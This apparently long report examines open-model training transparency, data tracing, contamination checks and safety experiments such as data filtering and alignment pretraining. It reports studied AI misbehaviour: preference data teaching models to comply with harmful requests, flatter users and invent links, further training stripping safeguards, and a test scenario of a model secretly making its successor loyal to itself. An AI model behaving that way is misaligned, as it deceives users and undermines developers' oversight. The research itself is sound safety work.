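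If frontier developers published less, blocked such copying or won a legal ban on it, open projects would have to run more experiments and create more data themselves. Their costs would rise even if chips kept getting cheaper.

### Could frontier developers publish too?

The cost of a training run is largely unrelated to the cost of publishing it. Marin can publish everything on a budget of a few million dollars, but this doesn't show that companies with billions could easily do the same. For a frontier developer, the cost of publishing has at least three parts, which differ greatly in size.

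The technical cost of publishing is small. A dataset of 45 trillion tokens, the size of Inkling's, would take up about 180 terabytes and cost roughly $50,000 a year to store. Storing a hundred checkpoints of a model ten times the size of Marin's would cost about $1.2 million a year. If cleaning up the code, writing documentation and distributing the files cost another $20 million, the total would be about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year. Only bitwise reproducibility would be expensive. At the slowdown measured for Open-1B, it would raise the cost of a $390 million run to $2.6 billion. The critics of closed developers are right that expense is not a strong reason for refusing to publish.

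The cost of legal exposure is harder to estimate. Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling's training data include public material that "may be subject to intellectual property protection", and it has released the weights without the data. If a developer publishes its training text, rights holders can search it for their work and use what they find in court. A frontier developer's data may include books and articles licensed under contracts that forbid redistribution, and conversations with users who never agreed to publication.

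Publishing only a list of sources would avoid part of this risk, but the list would still invite complaints. Fully open projects face the same laws, and Ai2 accepts some of the same risk. But Anthropic, with billions in revenue, is a much more attractive target for a lawsuit than a non-profit institute.

The largest part is probably the lost competitive advantage. A company that publishes its recipe and logs gives away the results of its experiments as well as the description of one run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final runs and about $4.5 billion on other research compute. A rival with the full record of a successful model could skip much of that exploration. It would still need tens of thousands of chips to repeat the run, so the few companies that already have them would benefit most, and they are also the developer's most dangerous competitors. Small open projects would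 gain knowledge but could not afford to use the recipe at full scale.

A modest loss of business would outweigh all the technical costs. If publication had cut Anthropic's revenue by 5% in the first half of 2026, the company would have lost about $0.8 billion. It has also committed to spending $518 billion on computing in the coming years, according to Reuters, and needs the revenue to pay for it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, describes Anthropic's core plan as using its models to build better ones, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If the developers are right that a small lead in AI research can grow by itself, a few months' advantage is worth far more to them than current sales suggest.

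Safety is a separate objection to full openness. Nobody can recall published weights, and a model that finds and exploits software flaws is dangerous if attackers can use it. The argument is strongest for withholding weights and the methods that produce dangerous skills, and much weaker for withholding an old training log or a list of web sources. It also deserves some scrutiny when it comes from companies with a strong commercial interest in secrecy.

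How much a company loses by publishing depends on how it makes money. NVIDIA sells chips, so it gains when others train models, and it has published far more data than most companies of its size. Thinking Machines gives away Inkling's weights and charges for a platform where customers adapt them. Arcee sells open models that businesses can run on their own machines. All three can afford to publish something that OpenAI or Anthropic sells, though none of them has published the complete training data for its largest model.

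The advantage also fades with time. Open-weight models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so a rival would gain little from the log of its 2022 training run. OpenAI still has not published that log. This may be because old data can lead to new lawsuits, or because the company still uses parts of the same dataset and methods in its current models. A frontier developer that wanted to show good faith at little risk could begin by publishing the training log and failed runs of a retired model, which reveal no copyrighted text and little that competitors don't already know.

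## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can measure what it does. If the developers have also published the training data and checkpoints, an assessor can look for the causes of that behaviour. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 listed four outside studies that had used its open material. They cover unintended behaviours, medical knowledge, the origins of social reasoning, and the reuse of published books. All four relied on public data or tools, but some needed much less than a fully open model.

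### Searching the training text

The simplest method is to look up the model's words in its training text. Ai2 offers a tool for this, OLMoTrace, on the website where people can try its models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2 32B, including the midtraining and post-training data.

The search needs an index, which Ai2 builds in advance. A program lists every position in the training text and sorts the list by the tokens that follow each position, much as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the middle entry to determine which half of the list to search, then repeats this with that half. Ai2 divides the index into 12 parts, and about 40 steps are enough to search each one.

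When a user asks for a trace, OLMoTrace goes through five steps:

1. It finds the longest matches. For each position in the response, it looks up everything from there to the end. Such a long passage almost never occurs in the training text, but the entries on either side of the place where it would belong are the closest matches. Comparing the passage with these two entries gives the longest match from that position. The program drops any match that lies inside a longer one, and no match may run past the end of a sentence.
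2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, p(t₁) · p(t₂) · … · p(t_n), and keeps those with the lowest products. Long phrases and rare words both lower the product. A response of 458 tokens keeps 23 matches, one for every 20 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
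4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The user's question and the model's response together serve as the query.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and listed documents that contain it, and the user could open one and follow a link to the original web page. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations, in which the average response was 458 tokens. The results were often only loosely related to the conversation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, and it rated the top document as relevant in 63 percent of cases.

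A match does not prove that the document caused the response, as Liu and colleagues warn users. Thousands of other pages may mention the Space Needle and the fair in different words, and the model could have learned the fact from any of them. In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem, and the line in which it calculated 210 ways to choose four things from ten appeared word for word in its post-training data. The model may have memorized that line, or it may have learned the method and produced the same line by applying it. Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" for Olmo 3, but the tracing can only find matching text and cannot establish which training data caused a response.

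Text search can also miss a document that influenced a response, because the two may share no long phrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name interrupts the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same technique on OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little copied text in any of them. Of the copied tokens, 86 percent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent in its decisions. Decisions are short, which explains some of the difference, but text search still reveals little about how the model reached its moral judgements.

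### Estimating a document's influence

Data attribution tries to estimate causes directly. The classical tool is the influence function, which predicts how the loss on a test question q would change if a training document z had counted slightly more:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the question. Each gradient points in the direction that raises its loss fastest, so training on the document moves the parameters against ∇L(z). H describes how the loss curves around the finished model. The result is negative if the document helped, meaning that learning from it also lowers the loss on the question.

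The calculation takes a great deal of computing power. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for each document, and computing these for the whole dataset takes about as much arithmetic as training the model on it once. Liu and colleagues searched for matching text instead because they considered influence functions impractical for trillions of tokens.

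The social-reasoning study on Ai2's list reduced the work by sampling. In Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty ask which kinds of text help Olmo 3 judge people's beliefs, feelings and intentions. They took 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents in Dolma 3, across 576 categories of topic and format. They estimated each document's influence on four benchmarks and combined the results by category. The full Dolma 3 pool holds several times 1.26 billion documents, so they seem to have sampled a smaller version.

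Performance on SocialIQA, the test of social reasoning, depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support, question-and-answer threads and writing about social life. Performance on the other three tests depended more on technical documents and science writing. In this respect, knowledge of social science was more like knowledge of science and engineering than like social reasoning.

Matlin and Chakraborty checked the estimates by making the finished model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. This is better evidence of a cause than the estimates alone, but Ai2 does not report the size of the difference. Unlearning also alters a finished model, and a model trained without those documents might have acquired the same ability from others.

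Methods that compare the model's internal activity need less computation. In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the preference training of OLMo 2, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They represented the unwanted behaviour and each training pair as vectors, or lists of numbers, recording differences in activity. They then ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors matched the behaviour's in direction. Using this ranking, they found pairs that had taught the model to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, and they confirmed the result by retraining with modified data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes retraining after removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapping their labels. Removing them significantly reduced the behaviour.

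Such rankings can fail on broader behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar test on worked examples that teach OLMo to follow instructions. Removing the highest-scoring examples often changed the behaviour less than removing random ones. A behaviour may come from thousands of ordinary examples that each encourage it slightly, rather than from a small set of documents. An assessor should therefore treat highly ranked examples only as possible causes until someone has retrained the model without them.

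### Checking test scores for contamination

Searching for test questions is easier than searching for causes, because the assessor knows exactly which text to look for. A common method cuts each question into overlapping word sequences and calculates

overlap = sequences found in the training data / all sequences in the question.

A 60-word question contains 48 sequences of 13 consecutive words. If 36 of them occur in the training data, the overlap is 75 percent. The assessor chooses a threshold, counts the questions above it, and compares the model's accuracy on questions above and below it. A question in the training data helps the model much less if the answer does not appear next to it. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of large open datasets, included checks for test material.

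A difference in accuracy between the groups does not prove that training on the questions raised the score, because the questions people copy most often may also be easier. A search can also miss paraphrased or translated questions, but it can establish that the exact test is absent. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) narrowed its analysis to OLMo 2 partly because the paper's test stories were certain not to be in that model's training data.

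With an open-weight model, the assessor has to test the model itself instead. They can prompt it with the first part of a test question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. One measure of the match is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the completion and the original. If a model reproduces hundreds of questions, it must have been trained on them or close copies. It may also have been trained on questions that it fails to reproduce, perhaps only once.

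### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, the lack of public training data made one result hard to interpret. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program normally rewards the model for correct answers, but researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, also improved considerably on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they could not have taught the model to solve the problems.

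*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to contamination. Qwen had apparently memorized many MATH-500 problems, and the extra training made it more likely to produce the stored answers. The study tested this with a benchmark the model could not have seen, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes as a generator of fresh arithmetic problems called RandomCalculation. Correct rewards led to lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

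*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes how much contamination explains. It notes that researchers had found leaked questions only in test sets such as MATH-500, and it proposes another mechanism. The training method limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities, a safeguard called clipping. With random rewards, this limit can reduce the model's entropy,

H = −Σ p · ln p,

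where p is the probability of each possible next token. Lower entropy means that the model chooses its favourite option more often. If a model's most likely answer to a problem is correct but it gives that answer only 40 percent of the time, sharpening its choices raises its score without teaching it anything.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined problems that Qwen got right only after training with false rewards. On MATH-500, the model had also become better at completing the text of these problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, its text completion had not improved, and its small gain in correct answers involved the same problems whichever kind of reward was used. The researchers attribute that gain to better use of existing abilities, such as setting out solutions in a more regular way. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorization as the older Qwen model, but Llama and OLMo,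 which come from other developers, did not.

OLMo's result is more useful than Llama's because anyone can search OLMo's training data to see whether it contains the problems. With Llama, a negative result could mean that the data was clean or that the test missed something. Ai2 has released versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so others can repeat such experiments on a model whose earlier training is public.

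The comparison makes contamination the best explanation for most of the gain on MATH-500 but does not settle the dispute, because OLMo and Qwen differ in many other ways, including how much mathematics their training data contained. Both mechanisms could have contributed, since sharpening a model's choices would make it reproduce a memorized answer more reliably. Only Alibaba can search Qwen's training data for the leaked problems.

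### Measuring memorized text

The completion test also works for ordinary documents. The assessor gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and counts how often it continues with the original words. If the data are public, the assessor can estimate this rate for the whole dataset by drawing passages at random. They can also count how many copies of each passage the dataset contains, and test similar passages the model never saw to measure how often it guesses correctly.

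Without the training data, an assessor has to guess which texts to test for memorisation. Language Hat's *Extracting Books from LLMs* quotes the abstract of a paper by Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang, which reports that substantial amounts of copyrighted text can be extracted from open-weight models. The paper examines whether this is also true of commercial services, whose safeguards may prevent a model from reproducing memorised text.

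Memorization also changes during training. Ai2 describes a study with researchers at the Korean university KAIST, who continued training Olmo from early, middle and late checkpoints. About every 100 steps, they inserted new facts into the batch and left the rest unchanged. The model's confidence in a fact jumped after each appearance and then slowly faded. It learned exact repetitions quickly but forgot them faster than paraphrases. Testing only the finished model can therefore miss text it could have recited earlier.

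The book study on Ai2's list, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), compares self-published bestsellers on Amazon. Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University and his colleagues used a detector to select 200 books in which more than 25 percent of the text appeared to come from AI, and 200 in which none did. They then counted rare expressions of at least five words. An expression counted as rare if it occurred in one to five other books in Google Books and nowhere in the web text indexed by infini-gram, the search engine behind OLMoTrace.

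Rare expressions covered 41.6 percent of the text in the books with AI writing and 37.2 percent in the others. The gap was 7.2 points among the 50 highest-earning books in each group. The average was 19.1 percent in 200 literary books that had won or been nominated for awards. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) notes that these literary books were a reference point and did not match the bestsellers in market.

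The results suggest that AI-written bestsellers draw somewhat more on the wording of earlier books, but they do not show that any particular model memorized any particular book. Nobody knows which models produced the text, and human authors in the same genres reuse almost as much. The study used the web text only to exclude expressions that are common online, so it needed a large searchable collection but not a fully open model. To prove memorization, an assessor would have to generate text with a model like Olmo and search that model's training data.

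### Finding the stage at which a behaviour appeared

Checkpoints let an assessor find when a behaviour appeared during training. The assessor runs the same test on a series of checkpoints, finds where the result changes, and looks up what the developers were doing at the time. *Traces of Social Competence* did this for false-belief tasks, which ask where a person will look for an object that was moved while they were away. OLMo 2 began to do better than chance after seeing about 12.5 percent of its training data. As training continued, its results on these tasks diverged from its results on stories in which the person's belief is true. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks the values Olmo expresses across post-training checkpoints.

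It is easier to find when a model's behaviour changed than why. The data mix and the learning rate both change when midtraining begins, so a sudden change in behaviour at that point could come from either. Ai2 also merges several versions of the model during OLMo 2's midtraining, which is another possible cause. To separate these causes, researchers have to restart training from the last checkpoint before the change and alter one thing at a time.

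Such experiments are cheaper on small models. Alongside its list of studies, Ai2 announced Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, a shared design and checkpoints from throughout training. It is meant to replace Pythia, whose 2023 models no longer resemble current ones. Olmicro will help researchers study how abilities develop with model size, but they can't use it to study behaviours that appear only in much larger models.

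### Unwanted lessons in preference data

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the Goodfire study on Ai2's list, tried to predict, before training a model, what it would learn. It examined Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs of answers according to Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*. Reading every pair would take far too long, and a general impression of the data would miss lessons that apply only to certain prompts.

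The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognizable concept. They grouped related features and compared how often each group was active in the preferred and the rejected answer. This gives every pair a score u, which is positive if the preferred answer contains more of the concept. For each cluster of similar pairs, they calculated

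Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u outside it).

Subtracting the outside average removes effects that run through the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. Predictions about concepts across the dataset accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for specific kinds of prompt accounted for 58 percent, perhaps because many of those kinds make up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

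The most serious discovery was that some preferred answers in Dolci comply with harmful requests that the rejected answers refuse. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B all refused harmful requests less often after preference training, though Goodfire trained the 70B model on Tulu 3, an older Ai2 dataset, instead of Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the training made them more compliant in general, which is partly what developers want.

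The method also found lessons that few people would think to test for. Some examples taught the model to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, add invented links to answers on sensitive subjects, or recognize which benchmark a question came from. Another cluster rewarded bizarre fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Ai2 (2026) writes that preference training made Olmo more willing to write such stories, but Bhalla and colleagues measured this on Llama trained with Olmo's data. Finding out whether Olmo behaves the same way would require running the test on Olmo.

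The fan fiction also shows how easily an assessor can blame the wrong stage. Even after Bhalla and colleagues removed the suspicious pairs, preference training made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the worked examples from the previous stage. They could not have discovered this without the data for both stages.

### Gaps in knowledge of drugs

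Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked whether models know individual drugs or only recognize the endings of their names. Drug names are systematic, and "-cillin", for example, indicates a type of antibiotic. The researchers took 653 real drugs and replaced the ending, the stem or both with invented syllables. "Ampicillin" became "dimicillin", which does not exist. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the right definition, or to treating the drug as real. The contribution of the ending is

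ending score = (p_ending − p_neither) / (p_full − p_neither),

where p_full is the probability for the real name, p_ending for a name with only the real ending, and p_neither for a completely invented name. If these are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, the ending alone accounts for 83 percent of the model's apparent knowledge. Similar scores measure the stem and the combination of both parts.

| What Olmo 3 7B Instruct mainly relied on | Multiple choice | Question about treatment |
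|---|---|---|
| No reliable difference from an invented name | 384 drugs (59%) | 334 drugs (51%) |
| The ending | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) |
| The whole name | 115 (18%) | 172 (26%) |
| The stem | 11 (2%) | 34 (5%) |
| A mixture | 23 (4%) | 33 (5%) |

Relying on a drug name's ending can cause errors. Olmo, for instance, attributed naphazoline's mechanism to antazoline. The models' explanations also rarely mentioned the ending, so a user could not tell that an answer was a guess.

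The open training data added less to this study than Ai2's summary suggests. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) states that the rarer a drug was in training, the more the answers seemed to depend on its ending. Mo and colleagues found such a link only in the multiple-choice test, and it was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the questions about treatment, the correlation was −0.06 and not statistically significant. Knowledge of whole names rose slightly with the drug's frequency in training in both tests, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.19.

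Olmo's checkpoints provided better evidence about how the habit develops. The model learned early in training to associate name endings with types of drug, and learned to recognize individual names later. This fits the idea that the model still relies on endings for rare drugs, but confirming it would require training a model on more text about those drugs.

### The limits of tracing

Searching a large dataset requires an index stored on expensive disks. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports an index size of 7 bytes per token and indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine. At that rate, the 18 trillion tokens of Marin's largest run would take about 26 days to index and fill 126 terabytes. Fast cloud disks cost around $100 per terabyte a month, so keeping the index online would cost about $150,000 a year, but one host can serve everyone. *Infini-gram* also warns that a good search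 tool makes private, copyrighted or offensive text in the data easier to find.

Text generated by closed models is a more fundamental obstacle, because outsiders cannot trace a fact or opinion back beyond the generated document. A project can at least record the model, instructions and source text used to generate each document.

Even with perfect records, much of the evidence is correlational, because documents that mention a subject often also differ in style, quality and length. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn categories from pretraining text, describes its own findings as only correlational for this reason. It also found that the data features that help a model learn categories change with the model's size, so a result from a small open model may not apply to a larger one.

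Applying the results to closed models is harder still. The drop in refusals appeared in both Llama and Olmo, which suggests that it depends more on the preference data than on the base model. But both datasets came from Ai2, and a commercial laboratory may have removed such examples from its own data. Mo and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models, which are closed, also accepted invented drug names with real endings. They could not calculate the ending scores for many closed models because the developers do not release the necessary probabilities. An assessor can use findings from open models to decide what to test in a closed one, but only the closed model's developer can check whether the cause is the same.

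## Testing safety measures by training with and without them

Searching the training data can suggest that certain documents shaped a model's behaviour. To confirm this, researchers have to train a second model without those documents and compare the two. They can test a safety measure the same way, by training one model with it and one without. If nothing else differs between the two, any difference in behaviour larger than the usual variation between runs comes from the measure.

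People who can use a model only through an interface can't run this experiment, because they don't control its training. Comparing two companies' models is a poor substitute, since the models differ in data, design, size and post-training all at once. With downloaded weights, researchers can test measures applied after pretraining, such as teaching the model to refuse, but they can't remove a document from the pretraining data. They can try to make the model unlearn what the document taught it, but the effect is usually superficial. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which at most a few hundred steps of further training undid such safeguards.

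Commercial developers can run the full experiment privately. Several say they filter harmful text out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

With a public recipe, an outsider can change one item and train again, either from the beginning or from a published checkpoint. Ai2 suggests starting from a checkpoint to test a different recipe. This is cheaper, and the new model shares most of its training with the original, but it can only test changes to the later part of training.

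The scores of a single pair of models can still differ by chance, because the random seed alone changes them. If s is the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs, the gap between the two models, as with a rerun, should exceed about 2.8 s before anyone relies on it. If researchers train n models of each kind and compare the average scores, the threshold falls to 2.8 s/√n, or 1.4 s for four of each.

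Changing only one thing is also hard, because removing documents shrinks the dataset, and researchers must then either train on less text or replace what they removed. Most studies replace it by repeating some of the remaining text.

### Removing text about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known experiment of this kind. EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, using the design of the older Pythia models. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality, more scientific material. For some models they used all of this data, and for others they first removed most of the text about dangerous biology.

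In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, EleutherAI reasons that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but that the model is still of little help if it never learned the dangerous facts.

The filter had two stages. The first searched for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and flagged any document containing two or more of them. In the second, a small classifier selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that it would also recognize the subject outside scientific journals.

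In a test set, the word list alone caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the web data, it flagged 8.4 percent of documents, or about 35 million. The classifier kept many of these in the data. In the second phase of training, for example, the list alone removed 9.4 percent of the documents, while the list and classifier together removed 5.0 percent.

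O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running the two-stage filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83 percent of the computation for one training run. Filtering probably used a much larger share of chip time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 chip-hours if it used the whole cluster, while training a model took 15,632 chip-hours. However, a project has to filter its data only once and can then train any number of models on the result.

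The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a second version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer when the other choices are not shown.

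| Filter in the first and second phase | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then two stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages in both | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
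| Two stages, then word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about the level of guessing on the harder version of the test. On multiple choice, they still scored about 10 points above guessing, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such questions. Their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly suffered, although some MMLU questions are about biology.

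The model in the third row of the table seems to have better general abilities than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which it scored 7 points higher. Removing text on viruses is unlikely to have caused that gain, which more likely reflects ordinary variation between runs. Differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table therefore mean little.

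### How long the effect lasted

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on the papers the test was based on. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards. The main competing method, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly failed even when the team trained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

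O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $200 at current rental prices, and an attacker who could do that could train for longer. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle, because producing the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000. The documents a filter removes could give attackers such data, so a fully open project should think carefully before publishing them. O'Brien's team released its models, code and unfiltered training mix, but withheld its filtered dataset as a precaution.

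Filtering does not help if the user supplies the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore regain much of what the filter removed, at least where the information is public. The team points out that a person could then also search without the model.

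The team also tried to go further than filtering by having a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and adding the rewritten papers to the training data. They expected this to confuse the model being trained, but its score on the hazardous questions often rose instead. They suspect that the false papers still taught it enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

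Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the knowledge, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without learning any particular fact.

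### Training on stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a model trained on stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power becomes more likely to behave that way when told that it is an AI assistant. Web text contains many such stories and articles.

The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was an unfiltered model based on a *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint, which saved a pretraining run. The second was trained without text about AI, which made up about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the full data plus about 1 percent generated text in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions, choosing badly in the text for one model and well in the text for the other. The generated stories, news articles, lectures and papers came to about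 11 billion tokens in all.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The generated text dealt with situations from the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but none of it was written for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

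| Model before post-training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions for which the researchers had generated no text and persisted after post-training. All four models went through the same post-training, based on Ai2's public data for Olmo 3. When the prompt then asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

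The researchers also tried adding the examples only in a final stretch of one billion tokens, half of which were generated. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples were present throughout training. Developers could therefore try the method on a base model they already have.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. They raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. The unfiltered model's 45 percent rate of misaligned choices is closer to no preference than to a preference for misbehaviour, since random answers would give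 50 percent.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They trained each version only once, and their error bars show variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs. Random variation between runs might explain a gap of 6 points, though not one of 36. The questions offer two ready-made answers, so they measure which action the model endorses, not what it would do during a long task with real tools. The post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that commercial developers now use. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

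Tice and colleagues call the loss of ability minimal, since the average over seven benchmarks fell by only 2 to 4 points. But the model trained on good examples throughout lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. The versions trained on them late kept more of their reasoning ability but lost 6 points on MMLU. With one run of each, it is unclear how much of this is chance, which a developer would want to know before adopting the method.

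### Removable knowledge

A filtered model can't help a legitimate virologist, so a developer that wants to serve both virologists and the public has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) notes that the cost of filtering grows in proportion to the number of versions. Each version would add about $31,000 at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, at $2 per chip-hour, and $3 million to $14 million at the scale of Marin's largest run.

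Several research teams are trying to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. In one method, GRAM, text on a hazardous subject updates only the parameters in a module set aside for that subject. The accompanying post, *Modular pretraining enables access control*, reports that removing the module has nearly the same effect as filtering that text out of the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with AE Studio, has not applied it to its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

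Such methods may also handle imperfect labels better. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), when developers mislabel a harmful document as harmless, some of its influence still ends up in the removable part. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the idea to mixture-of-experts models. The developer keeps the hazardous experts during post-training so that they continue to absorb hazardous knowledge, then removes them before release.

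A fully open project that uses this method has to give up some of its openness. It has to withhold any checkpoint saved before the removal, which still contains the hazardous part, and the complete data, which anyone could use to train that part again.

### Model suites for paired experiments

Most researchers can't train a 7-billion-parameter model even once, so they depend on suites, sets of models of different sizes made with one recipe. EleutherAI's Pythia was the standard suite after 2023, but Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out that Pythia's largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU and takes in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

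The Olmicro models, which Ai2 released in November 2026 to replace Pythia, have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Pretraining ranged from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Ai2 then trained each model on 100 billion tokens in midtraining and another 100 billion tokens of long documents. It published 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, so researchers can start a new run from almost any point in training and, for example, repeat the midtraining with and without a filter.

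The largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 on Ai2's benchmarks, about the same as SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 predicted this score to within 0.3 points by fitting a trend to the four smaller models. A researcher can check a safety measure the same way, by testing whether its effect on the four smaller models predicts its effect on the largest.

Findings about Olmicro's inner workings may not apply to models that use ordinary attention throughout, because four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent. These layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every token with all earlier ones, which saves memory on long texts.

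The model suites from the two safety studies are public, so other researchers can examine how a model that never learned something differs internally from one that learned to hide it. Researchers can also use matched models to study data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful material in training data, and to test defences against it.

### The price of a pair

The estimates below cover training only. Like the earlier cost estimates, they use the rule of thumb for total FLOP and assume 10¹⁸ operations per H100-hour and a price of $2 per hour.

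| Experiment | H100-hours per model | One pair | Three models of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 600 | $2,400 | $7,200 |
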